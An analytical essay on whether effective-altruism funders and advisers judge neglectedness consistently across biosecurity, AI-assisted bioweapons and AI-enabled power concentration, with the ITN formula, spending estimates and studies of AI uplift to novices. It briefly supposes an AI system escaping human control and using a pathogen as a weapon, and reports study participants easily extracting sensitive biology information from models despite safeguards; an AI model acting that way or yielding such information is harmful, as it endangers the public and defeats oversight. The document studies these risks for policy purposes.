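# Is neglectedness judged consistently across biosecurity, cybersecurity and political power?

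## What neglectedness measures and why consistency is in question

Neglectedness, also called uncrowdedness, measures how few resources, in money or people, already go to a problem. Together with importance and tractability, it forms the ITN framework for choosing which of the world's problems to work on. The framework is most common in effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or per year of work. The reasoning is that when many capable people already work on a problem, they have probably taken the best opportunities, so a newcomer adds less.

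AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, drew much of its early money from that movement. Its funders and researchers took up AI-assisted bioweapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks, although biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens) was already a large field and cybersecurity a larger one. Yet according to a common complaint, they left aside AI-enabled power concentration, the danger that a small group might use AI to gain vast unchecked power, because political scientists already study power. If the complaint is right, the existence of a big, old discipline counted against one problem and not against the other two. The complaint depends on two claims, either of which could be false: that people in AI safety actually gave crowding as their reason, and that differences in crowding don't justify treating the three problems differently.

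Two organisations have published enough of their reasoning to check. One of them, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice and keeps a list of the world's most pressing problems. Risks from advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics have been at the top of the list since 2016, and AI-enabled seizures of power are now near the top. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks) and stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI.

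The second organisation is Coefficient Giving, a funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It reported having helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has funded AI safety work since 2015 and also runs a biosecurity programme. The two organisations' judgments are not independent, since 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving among its advisers.

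### The three factors and the formula

The framework began with the funder Open Philanthropy, whose *GiveWell Labs update and priority causes* proposed an early form that chose causes on two grounds, "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines importance, tractability and neglectedness exactly, though it calls the first two scale and solvability. Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people work on the problem now or how much money it receives.

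Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, found three uses of the term. Some writers call a cause neglected if extra resources would lead to more promising projects, others if they care about it much more than society does, and others if few people or dollars go to it. Only the last can be checked by counting, and it is the sense the formula requires.

The quantity everyone is after is marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or the next person, as opposed to the average one. Write I for the importance of a problem, r for the resources spent on it, and p(r) for the share of it that those resources solve. The good done is then I × p(r). If current spending is R, the next unit of resources adds

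marginal value = I × p′(R)

where p′(R) is the slope of the curve at the present level of spending. Multiplying and dividing by R changes nothing, but it sorts the expression into three parts:

marginal value = I × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R)

The part in square brackets is tractability, the progress made per proportional increase in resources. A one per cent increase in spending is R/100 units, so it solves about R × p′(R)/100 of the problem. (80,000 Hours asks about a doubling of resources instead of a tiny increase.) The last part, 1/R, is neglectedness. So marginal value is importance × tractability × neglectedness.

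This algebra holds for any smooth curve, so it doesn't show that neglected problems are better to work on. That conclusion needs a further assumption, that returns diminish. If progress were strictly proportional to money, so that the thousandth million did as much as the first, the bracket would grow in step with R, the two would cancel, and crowding would be irrelevant.

If each doubling of spending on a hypothetical cattle disease clears another tenth of the original problem, the first tenth costs $1 million when spending starts at $1 million. The next tenth costs $2 million, and the one after that $4 million. Once spending reaches $64 million, another tenth costs $64 million, and an extra $1 million clears about a fifth of a percentage point. A donor would have done roughly 45 times as much good by giving that $1 million when spending was still $1 million. The disease is equally important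 at both levels of spending and, on the doubling definition, equally tractable, so the difference comes entirely from R.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the fullest argument for expecting logarithmic returns. He considered areas made up of many separate problems, such as a research field or a lobbying programme. He assumed that the difficulty of the problems ranges over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Each tenfold step in difficulty then contains about as many problems, and offers about as much benefit, as the step before, but takes ten times the resources. Returns are therefore logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. A companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), cites data on drug approvals, industrial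 experience curves and past research progress in support.

The logarithmic curve is only a rough fit. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, 100 equally valuable problems are each 5 per cent harder than the last, and workers who know nothing about their difficulty work on all of them at once. When effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 on a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He also warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. The most neglected problems are near the beginning, so the rule is least reliable for the problems it ranks highest.

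The assumption of diminishing returns is also open to doubt in politics. A bill needs a majority, and votes short of a majority may achieve nothing, so the returns to persuasion can rise steeply before they fall. The forum essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* and the discussion beneath it make this argument. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales within a problem area, but regards diminishing returns as the norm. How returns change as more work is done remains an open question for a field as young and political as AI-enabled power concentration.

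### Where the boundary of the problem falls

The formula treats R as a number that someone could look up. In practice somebody has to decide first what belongs to the problem.

Suppose the cattle disease has a rare and deadly strain, and each doubling of useful spending clears another tenth of the strain. One project spends $1 million a year on the strain alone. The other $63 million goes to vaccines, veterinary laboratories and farm inspections for the disease in general. A narrow count includes only resources aimed at the dangerous version of the problem, which here is $1 million. A broad count includes everything spent in the established field, which here is $64 million. Quality-adjusted spending falls between the two because it starts with the broad count and discounts money that does little about the risk in question.

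| Count | Share of the other $63 million included | R | Strain cleared by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | None | $1 million | 10 percentage points |
| Quality-adjusted spending | One tenth | $7.3 million | 1.9 percentage points |
| Broad count | All | $64 million | 0.2 percentage points |

The three answers differ by a factor of 45, and which one is right depends on how much the vaccines and laboratories help against the strain. All three fields raise the same question of how much existing work helps against the specific threat. It is unclear, for example, whether a hospital's stock of masks would help in an engineered pandemic, or whether a study of how democracies fail would help against a coup that needs no soldiers.

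80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, the work of people consciously aiming at the problem, and accounts for everyone else's contribution under tractability. In principle, this correction works. If all $63 million helps against the strain, then doubling the dedicated $1 million clears only 0.2 percentage points, and the low tractability score offsets the high neglectedness score. A broad count would give the same final answer. Either count works as long as it is combined with importance and tractability scores for the same problem.

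However, people often quote neglectedness by itself, which removes that protection. They can then truthfully say of the same problem that "only a handful of people work on this", using a narrow count, or that "there is already a whole discipline for that", using a broad one.

80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Two points on its scale represent a factor of ten, and it is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. If redefining a problem changed R a hundredfold and left the other two scores the same, it would turn a tie into a confident ranking.

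People judging neglectedness have similar freedom in choosing what to compare a cause with. *Everything is neglected*, another forum essay, points out that anyone can make a cause look neglected by comparing it with something that gets more money, such as ice cream, on which Americans spend $15 billion a year. The essay recommends comparing the specific options a donor is choosing between, and holds that narrower comparisons are generally better. This is consistent with the warning from 80,000 Hours, because narrow comparisons are fine if both sides are narrow.

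Neglectedness also depends on whose money counts, and Coefficient Giving has defined this in more than one way. On an older page, *Cause Selection*, it prefers causes that get less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". The current page, *Strategic Cause Selection*, refers to donors, businesses and governments. The announcement of the organization's new name defines neglectedness as the amount of philanthropic resources alone. The current page also mixes methods in its examples, comparing worldwide research funding for cancer and tuberculosis but giving only philanthropic funding for lead poisoning. If governments and companies do most of the spending in a field, a donor could use accurate figures to call it either crowded or neglected, depending on the definition.

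80,000 Hours also uses different units for different problems. Its problem list gives the number of people working against AI-enabled power grabs, a handful, but the annual funding for preventing engineered pandemics. Its scoring table allows a conversion, because it equates one full-time worker with $100,000 a year. The conversion doesn't correct for differences in how broadly each count defines the relevant work.

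### Objections to the heuristic

A fair number of people in effective altruism think neglectedness deserves much less weight than it gets. Their criticisms matter for consistency because, if some of them are right, an organisation could be excused for ignoring how crowded a field is altogether.

The bluntest objection is that neglectedness is only a stand-in for tractability. In a post on the effective altruism forum, *tlevin's Quick takes*, tlevin (2025) called the concept a disaster for effective altruism, while conceding that the word was hyperbole. On this view, heavy spending is merely evidence that others have already tried the best solutions, and people should assess importance and tractability for the next dollar directly. tlevin allows that the heuristic may help in scanning thousands of possible causes. A better defence is that the amount of existing effort also bears on whether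 someone else would do the work anyway. If ten funders are ready to pay for a study, an eleventh adds nothing by paying for it, however good the study is, and an estimate of the study's quality will not reveal what the other funders plan to do.

Another criticism is that the framework can count the same observation more than once. A problem that nobody works on scores highly on neglectedness, but it also looks important because it remains unsolved, and tractable because nobody has yet tried the easy things. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the informal version of the framework can lead to this double counting, and offers the quantitative version as the solution. That version asks what a doubling of effort would achieve, which takes the present level of effort out of the tractability score. This is hard to apply to a nearly empty field such as AI-enabled power concentration, where a doubling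 might mean hiring a few dozen people and there are no past results to reason from. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* concedes that the problem's tractability cannot yet be judged because hardly anyone has tried to prevent it, so the argument for working on it depends a good deal on its neglectedness score.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* raises a different objection, that diminishing returns favour neglected causes only if other funders distribute their money without much insight. It models the impact of a cause as (k + u) × ln r, where k is what an observer can see of the cause's importance and tractability, u is what the observer cannot see, and r is the money the cause receives. The marginal impact of another dollar is then (k + u)/r. If r is unrelated to u, a small r indicates a high marginal impact. But if better-informed funders have put their money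 where u is high, a small r suggests that u is low, and the advantage of neglected causes shrinks. The advantage disappears if everyone else is rational, is as well informed as the observer and shares the observer's values, because all funded causes then have the same marginal impact and the rest are unfunded because they are worse.

80,000 Hours accepts most of this. It agrees that neglectedness is a good proxy only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and its main example of a bad reason is that most people place little value on future generations. The essay gives much the same advice, which is to look for causes that others underrate because their values differ. For an established field, this means asking what the people in it are trying to achieve, rather than how large it is. Many people who work in biosecurity might give little thought to the worst possible pandemic. The same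 might or might not be true of political scientists and permanent dictatorship. Two fields with equal budgets could therefore deserve opposite treatment, and someone who treated them differently would be consistent, provided they had checked the aims of people in each field.

The last and most practical criticism is that if an analyst can estimate what the next million dollars will achieve, the total already spent drops out of the calculation, just as R cancels in the formula. Established fields contain gaps that don't show up in the total but can be found by looking directly. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Amber Dawn, 2023) makes this point. The amount spent on preventing nuclear war, for instance, is a poor guide to how much goes to growing food after one. Coefficient Giving now takes a similar view, that a cause "doesn't need to be neglected"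 for it to fund work there, because a donor with expertise can find points of leverage in a crowded field. Over the last decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance.

This seems right as a rule for choosing grants, but it is less useful for choosing between whole fields. 80,000 Hours says direct estimates are extremely hard to make for some kinds of work, including political advocacy, original research, and any field without known or well-studied interventions. Work against AI-enabled power concentration fits all of those descriptions, and much of the work on AI-assisted bioweapons fits at least one. People still use the crude heuristic in such fields because they have little evidence on which to base direct estimates.

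### What a fair test of consistency requires

Differing judgments of neglectedness are inconsistent only if the same actor made them, and "AI safety" is a loose collection of funders, laboratories, advisers and people posting on forums. If a researcher dismisses political risk as a job for political scientists while a foundation funds biosecurity, they disagree, but neither is being inconsistent. Even comparing judgments within one organisation may overstate inconsistency, since its profiles may have different authors who never compared methods.

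The judgments must also rest on counts that use the same unit, the same sources of money and, above all, the same breadth. A narrow count for pandemics should be compared with a narrow count for power concentration, and a broad count of pandemic preparedness with a broad count of the defence of democracy. Anyone who discounts spending in one field as irrelevant to the catastrophic risk should scrutinise spending in the other field the same way, though the discounts may differ in size.

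The date of a judgment matters for two reasons. Fields grow, so a problem that was neglected in 2016 may be crowded ten years later. Organisations also change their methods. 80,000 Hours (2017) announced that it was replacing a qualitative score for solvability with the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve, so scores from before February 2017 do not mean the same thing as later ones. Coefficient Giving's shift towards importance was gradual, which makes it harder to allow for. A 2015 judgment of one field and a 2025 judgment of another may therefore differ only because the organisation changed its method.

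Finally, the test has to use the reason the actor gave at the time. A low ranking does not show that anyone thought a problem was crowded, because a low score on either of the formula's other two factors can also push a highly neglected problem down the list. A funder that openly allows itself to enter crowded fields breaks no rule by entering one. It would be open to a charge of inconsistency if it then rejected a second field as crowded without considering whether the field's importance, or a gap within it, might make up for the crowding. The clearest case of selective use would be an actor that, in the same period, treated general spending in biosecurity or cybersecurity as irrelevant, counted all of political science as making work on power concentration less neglected, and gave no reason for the difference.

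An organisation that published nothing about a problem has left no judgment to examine. It may have thought the problem was crowded or hopeless, or it may never have considered it. A reason given years later in a conversation or forum comment, whether by a defender or a critic, is weak evidence of people's reasons at the time.

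## Biosecurity and AI-assisted bioweapons

Biosecurity covers natural pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons, and laboratory research that could accidentally start an outbreak or show someone how to start one. Governments were already spending billions of dollars a year on it when Open Philanthropy began investigating the field in 2013. Open Philanthropy still chose to fund the field, and its staff published their reasons at the time, so this is one of the few such decisions that outsiders can check.

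### Open Philanthropy's entry into the field

Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity* reports on that first brief investigation, which consisted mainly of conversations with four people who knew the field. It cites an estimate that the US federal government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012. Less than a tenth of this, $478 million, went to programmes solely for biosecurity. The rest went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as scientific research or general disaster preparedness.

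A funder could have used either number to judge how crowded the field was. Open Philanthropy gave more weight to foundation spending, which was very low. The Sloan Foundation had spent $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010 and then left the field, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left. Open Philanthropy knew of only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which made about $1.5 million in biosecurity grants in 2011.

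Open Philanthropy thought the gap was in the quality of governments' work. In 2011, the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center gave the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis. Because the government already spent so much, Open Philanthropy suspected that some form of advocacy would bring the highest returns.

Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, put biosecurity first among three leading candidates for funding, ahead of geoengineering research and risks from artificial intelligence. He acknowledged about $5 billion of government money but judged crowdedness by philanthropic attention. He defended this by arguing that governments and philanthropists have different incentives and constraints, and that a philanthropist might influence a much larger sum of public money. If a $1 million advocacy campaign moved even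 1 per cent of a $5 billion budget to better uses, it would redirect $50 million a year. He considered nuclear security more crowded on the same measure, with philanthropic funding in the tens of millions of dollars a year, and most of climate change more crowded still.

The leverage argument is reasonable, but it would apply to any field with a large public budget, and it counts government spending as a reason to enter a field, contrary to the usual heuristic. Berger also included government money in some cases. He described asteroid defence as more crowded than other causes because it had attention from NASA and a private foundation, and his figure of $10 million a year for geoengineering research came mostly from governments. Neither case changes his ranking much. Asteroids would have ranked low however he counted the money, because astronomers had already tracked most of the dangerous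 ones and the remaining chance of a possible global catastrophe was about 1 in 100,000 over the next century. Still, a reader in 2014 could not have told from the word "crowded" alone whose spending he meant.

By early 2015, biosecurity was Open Philanthropy's top priority among the catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy (2015) considered it the most threatening risk on its list, with the possible exception of AI, and the one best suited to hiring a specialist. It noted that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa might attract new money to the field, but it would be surprised if other funders paid for most of the promising work in the near future.

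In 2015 Open Philanthropy recommended an early grant of $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former senators and senior officials who were preparing recommendations for US policy. The panel expected to spend about $570,000. By February 2015 it had raised about $125,000, its early funding had all come from the biodefence industry, and it had postponed a meeting for lack of money. The field received billions of dollars in public funding, yet a project to set priorities for that funding struggled to raise about half a million. This shortfall is better evidence of a funding gap than any figure for total spending, because it bears directly on what would have happened without the grant.

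Open Philanthropy's staff also expected to disagree with the panel about priorities. They put more weight on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and less on agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. The staff wanted to protect people everywhere, while the panel was concerned with national defence. The staff had therefore looked at the aims of people in the field as well as its size. Open Philanthropy repeated the case for the field when it later made a second grant to the panel.

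Larger grants followed, including Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), which provided $16 million over three years to a leading US biosecurity think tank. The reasons also changed. In 2014 Berger considered natural pandemics the greatest current threat and engineered ones a growing danger for the future. Coefficient Giving's *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* (2018) rated engineered pathogens as the more likely source of a global catastrophe.

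Open Philanthropy's older programme page, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, listed more than 120 grants worth over $200 million but still referred to "relatively little philanthropic support in this area". Coefficient Giving's current page of the same name lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million and bases its case on how severe future outbreaks could be. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), the biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million this year.

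In 2014 nuclear security counted as more crowded than biosecurity because foundations gave it tens of millions of dollars a year. One funder now plans to give biosecurity more than that, so by the 2014 standard biosecurity is crowded too. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a training programme for biosecurity researchers with Coefficient Giving's support, reported in August 2026 that funders expected to direct hundreds of millions of dollars, and plausibly billions, into the field over the coming years. Coefficient Giving can consistently stay in the field because it now holds that a cause doesn't have to be neglected, but it can no longer cite neglectedness as a reason, as it did when it entered.

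Other funders made a simpler case. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argued that private philanthropy was critical partly because governments had failed to act even after COVID-19. Taken literally, this would mean counting public spending as almost nothing when judging neglectedness. Few specialists would discount it that heavily, and the most careful attempt to find the right discount arrived at a smaller one.

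### Gregory Lewis's quality adjustment

In 2020 Gregory Lewis, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* for 80,000 Hours, replacing a 2016 profile of biosecurity. Lewis was concerned with biological events bad enough to threaten humanity's long-term future, and suggested the death of 10 per cent of the world's population as a rough threshold. He thought antibiotic resistance fell short even in a worst-case model where it killed 100 million people over 35 years, since humanity had lived without antibiotics for most of its history.

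The threshold is high enough that most ordinary biosecurity spending goes toward smaller threats. Lewis rated the issue "somewhat neglected". He estimated current spending at billions of dollars a year, which a "guesstimated quality adjustment" reduced to about $1 billion.

He showed only part of his working. For the United States in 2019, he added two lines of the federal health-security budget, $1.6 billion for biosecurity and $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness, together about 23 per cent of a $14 billion total. He said some of the remaining money was probably relevant too. He published no list of programmes worldwide and no weights for discounting them. A note in the current 80,000 Hours profile adds that most of the $1 billion is for work that doesn't explicitly target global catastrophes but is still disproportionately useful against them.

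Lewis did describe the idea behind the adjustment. He pictured each existing effort as an arrow whose length is the money invested and whose direction shows how closely the work lines up with preventing a global catastrophe. One way to turn that picture into arithmetic is to give each programme a weight between 0 and 1:

adjusted spending = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃ + …

where s is what a programme spends and a is how well it is aligned. If the American $3.2 billion had been the whole field, an adjusted total of $1 billion would imply an average weight of about 0.3. If the world total had been $10 billion, the average would be 0.1. Since Lewis gave the total only as "billions", readers can't tell how severe his discount was, and nobody could apply the same one to another field.

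His evidence for some discount is nonetheless good. The Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty against states developing such weapons, had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Its 2018 meeting ended a day early because the money ran out. Over the same period, governments had spent billions developing and stockpiling anthrax vaccines. A field that allocated its money by the risk of global catastrophe would probably not have made both choices.

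There are also good reasons not to discount general spending too far. Disease surveillance detects small outbreaks and large ones, and measures against weapons proliferation stop attacks of every size. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told 80,000 Hours that the world would rely on the same public health, clinical and pharmaceutical systems in a catastrophe as in an ordinary epidemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who supplied some of Lewis's risk estimates, wrote in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that much standard health spending probably also reduces existential risk. Lewis took this overlap into account in his $1 billion estimate. He knew of only three main centres working explicitly on global catastrophic biological risks, so counting only explicit work would have produced a far smaller figure and made the problem look much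 more neglected.

Lewis accepted that biosecurity was much less neglected than AI safety, which then received tens of millions of dollars a year, and he ranked biosecurity below AI. But he claimed that a problem can be less neglected than AI safety and still be short of money. As direct evidence, he cited a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on joint human and animal health programmes would make pandemics 20 per cent less likely and yield an annual return of 14 to 49 per cent. He thought this optimistic, and calculated that if the programmes reduced the risk by only 10 per cent, the benefits would roughly equal the costs.

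Lewis wrote in a note that if existing biosecurity work already targeted the worst risks closely, the problem would look more like climate change or global health, which he called huge but not as neglected. His judgment of neglectedness therefore depended on the discount, which was a guess.

His career advice was consistent with this. He saw three ways to help: join the existing field and do its ordinary work, steer the field towards the worst risks, or work separately from it. He preferred steering the field. He argued that a vaccine researcher motivated by effective altruism is fairly easy to replace with another competent researcher, but someone with the same motivation who decides how to divide a science budget is much harder to replace. He thought the field's size made steering it more valuable, because so many people and so much money were already close to the problem.

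### The current profile

COVID-19 changed both the spending and how 80,000 Hours described it. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the shorter profile that 80,000 Hours now recommends as an introduction, reports that the United States spent roughly $17 billion on biodefence in 2019 and that the amount had "only grown" since, reaching $27 billion by 2026. The profile cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spent around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, and describes work on the most catastrophic pandemics as "especially neglected".

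"Only" is a strange word for a rise of nearly 60 per cent in seven years, and few people would call $130 billion modest. Lewis put US spending for 2019 at about $3 billion, while the current profile gives $17 billion for the same year. Lewis counted two budget lines, and the later figure must come from a broader definition of biodefence. Comparing Lewis's $3 billion with today's $27 billion would therefore wrongly suggest a ninefold increase.

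Multi-year and annual funding totals are easy to confuse. *How well-funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a forum post, added up the field's funding. A commenter pointed out that it seemed to have used a five-year total for US government spending instead of an annual one, and so had overstated the American share.

| What the count includes | Who gives it | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on disease outbreaks, 2024 estimate | 80,000 Hours | about $130 billion |
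| US biodefence, 2026 | 80,000 Hours | $27 billion |
| US biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, 2019 | Lewis | about $3 billion |
| Work on catastrophic biological risks, adjusted for quality, 2020 | Lewis | about $1 billion |
| People working full time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens, 2026 | Renaissance Philanthropy | fewer than 200 |

At the 80,000 Hours conversion rate, 200 people are equivalent to $20 million a year, which makes the broadest count 6,500 times the narrowest. That is a difference of nearly eight points on the 80,000 Hours scale, where a four-point difference is enough for a reasonably confident ranking. Even the narrow counts differ widely. Coefficient Giving alone expected to give more than $100 million in 2026, though much of its money pays for equipment and for projects by people who may not count as full-time specialists.

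Which count is closest to the truth depends on how much the $130 billion helps against an engineered pandemic. Many countries still have inadequate stocks of protective equipment, which suggests that it helps rather little. Vaccines and drugs work against particular pathogens, and an attacker might design around them, but a good mask works against anything that people breathe in. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, estimated that a stockpile of reusable respirators for essential workers around the world would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. That is $2.5 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of the $130 billion, so spending that was well aimed at the worst case would probably have covered it already.

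The phrase "especially neglected" is defensible for the worst pandemics, but 80,000 Hours offers little to measure neglectedness by. The only quality-adjusted figure in its current profile is Lewis's estimate of $1 billion, which appears in a note. He made that estimate six years ago, and there has been a pandemic since then.

80,000 Hours counts crowding against biosecurity when it compares the field with AI safety. It says that biosecurity's larger, better-established institutions may make progress easier, but also make the field arguably less neglected and therefore less pressing. Although interest in AI safety grew quickly from 2023, 80,000 Hours still considers it the more neglected field. It guesses that catastrophic pandemics are somewhat less pressing than risks from advanced AI overall, though "probably not massively" so. Biosecurity stays near the top of its list because of its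 importance and tractability, despite a middling score on neglectedness.

### How large the risk is

The risk estimates are therefore important, but they are far from settled. The profile relies most on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters and subject specialists estimated the probabilities of extreme events. The groups' median estimates for a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 ranged from roughly 1 to 3 per cent. For a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent, they ranged from 4 to 10 per cent, with forecasters at the low end and biological risk specialists at the high end. For human extinction, the medians ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100.

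80,000 Hours calls these the best figures available but gives reasons to distrust them. Nobody has shown that people can forecast accurately over decades. Individual answers differed by orders of magnitude. The organisers also chose specialists who already worked on catastrophic risks, and people who don't think such risks are serious rarely work on them.

Estimates of the chance of an existential biological catastrophe vary even more than counts of spending do. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance by 2120 at 3 per cent, which is 15,000 times the 0.0002 per cent James Fodor gave in a critical review of the book. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models of terrorism and warfare give about 0.02 per cent over the same period, but only by extrapolating from past attacks and wars to an event that kills five billion people.

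Lewis put the chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe this century, by his 10 per cent threshold, at around 1 per cent or more. He thought natural ones less likely, since disease has not wiped out humans in about 200,000 years. He acknowledged that much of this was judgment. Someone who accepted Fodor's figure could agree with everything Lewis wrote about neglectedness and still reasonably work on something else.

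Most of these estimates also measure extinction or something close to it, but the case for biosecurity doesn't depend on that alone. In 1979 anthrax accidentally released from a Soviet military laboratory killed about 60 people in a nearby town, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. COVID-19 killed millions. Even if the worst case is very unlikely, preparing for it would also help in smaller outbreaks, and a government can value that benefit without taking any view about the distant future.

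### AI-assisted bioweapons as a separate decision

Funding biosecurity in 2015 did not commit anyone to working on AI-assisted bioweapons. In the 2014 post that ranked biosecurity first, Berger mentioned AI-enabled crime as a nearer-term problem that many AI researchers thought worth addressing, but said he did not consider it a global catastrophic risk. He thought then that the danger from AI came from powerful autonomous systems. The idea that a chatbot might help someone make a pathogen came later, with language models that could answer scientific questions.

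Concern about AI-assisted bioweapons gained ground in 2023, when the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that large language models could make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, while specialised AI tools for biological design could increase the harm sophisticated attackers could do. That October, several leading AI companies and philanthropic partners created the AI Safety Fund. In one call for proposals, the fund asked researchers to measure how far language models could assist biological misuse. Christian Ruhl's guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, listed safeguards against AI misuse among promising things to fund. In *SecureBio*, his employer, Founders Pledge, also recommended unrestricted funding for the biosecurity non-profit of that name, and hoped it would expand its team working on the misuse of language models.

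Established biosecurity organisations also took up the subject. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has worked on biological threats for many years, addressed it in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*. Some of the people who raised the alarm were therefore already working in biosecurity and had not come to it from AI safety.

The arguments were mostly about new danger. An April 2026 announcement, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, warned that AI could make it easier for bad actors to pursue novel biological weapons. The call for proposals itself described an "urgent need" to test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards before a serious incident. The call included no count of how many people already worked on this.

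Testing was central to the case. Coefficient Giving wanted evaluations credible enough that a bad result would clearly prompt action, and safeguards that would hold up against attackers. People with access to AI models can work on both. A researcher can give a model hard virology questions and score the answers, and a company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or monitor who is using it. AI companies have since listed biological misuse among the risks they test for. An AI safety organisation can do this work without competing with a national public health agency, so a large health budget has little bearing on whether another model tester would be useful.

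Another reason to work on biosecurity is that an AI system that escaped human control might use a pathogen as a weapon or a threat, and might need fewer resources to do so than to launch a nuclear missile. 80,000 Hours makes this argument, and Coefficient Giving's call lists AI agents alongside terrorists and states among those who might acquire biological weapons. For people already worried about losing control of AI, biosecurity work is partly a way to remove one means by which an AI could do harm.

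*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, which draws on the thinking of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, calls the agenda of layered defences against engineered pathogens "severely neglected". This claim is about physical defences, while AI is mentioned as a possible reason the risk is growing.

These funders argued that the danger from AI-assisted bioweapons was new and that they could test for it, and they largely set aside the question of how crowded the field was. Any charge of inconsistency therefore needs care, because they did not call this field uncrowded while treating another risk as crowded by counting a whole discipline as work on it. Coefficient Giving had an excuse for setting the question aside, since it had worked in biosecurity for years and was extending an existing programme.

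### Whether AI helps novices

An argument about danger depends more on the evidence for that danger than on how many people work in the field. Early results were reassuring. In an exercise published in January 2024, the RAND Corporation asked teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model.

Models then improved quickly. In 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other organisations published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. This shows that a model can know more than most specialists about solving laboratory problems,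 but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge.

Two studies from 2026 tested beginners directly, and their results appear to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with little biological training worked through eight sets of tasks on a computer, either with language models or with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

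*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested the effect of language models in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together represented the stages of working with a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI reduced success) to 2.62.

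The two results are consistent if, by 2025, the main obstacle was manual skill and no longer reading and planning. A model can explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still performs it incorrectly. But the laboratory trial can't rule out an effect large enough to matter, because its completion rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to detect a modest difference. The trial is the best available evidence about novices in a laboratory in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about novices now because today's models are much more capable than the ones it tested.

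The evidence about experts is weaker still. A state programme or a trained biologist already has the manual skill that the novices lacked, and might benefit more from better designs or faster solutions to technical problems. 80,000 Hours thinks specialised biological AI is, for now, mostly useful to people who are already highly skilled. Coefficient Giving has asked for studies, modelled on those with novices, of whether AI can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens.

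Some biosecurity researchers doubt the AI-specific case. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, pointed out that pathogens and toxins can already cause widespread harm without AI, and argued that governments need tools that work whatever the source of the threat. Older scepticism concerns the practical difficulty of biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that many past weapons programmes failed for operational reasons, even when they had money and scientists. Lewis accepted this in 2020, and thought advances in biotechnology would probably do more to spread scientific knowledge than to remove those obstacles. The result of the laboratory trial is roughly what these sceptics would have predicted.

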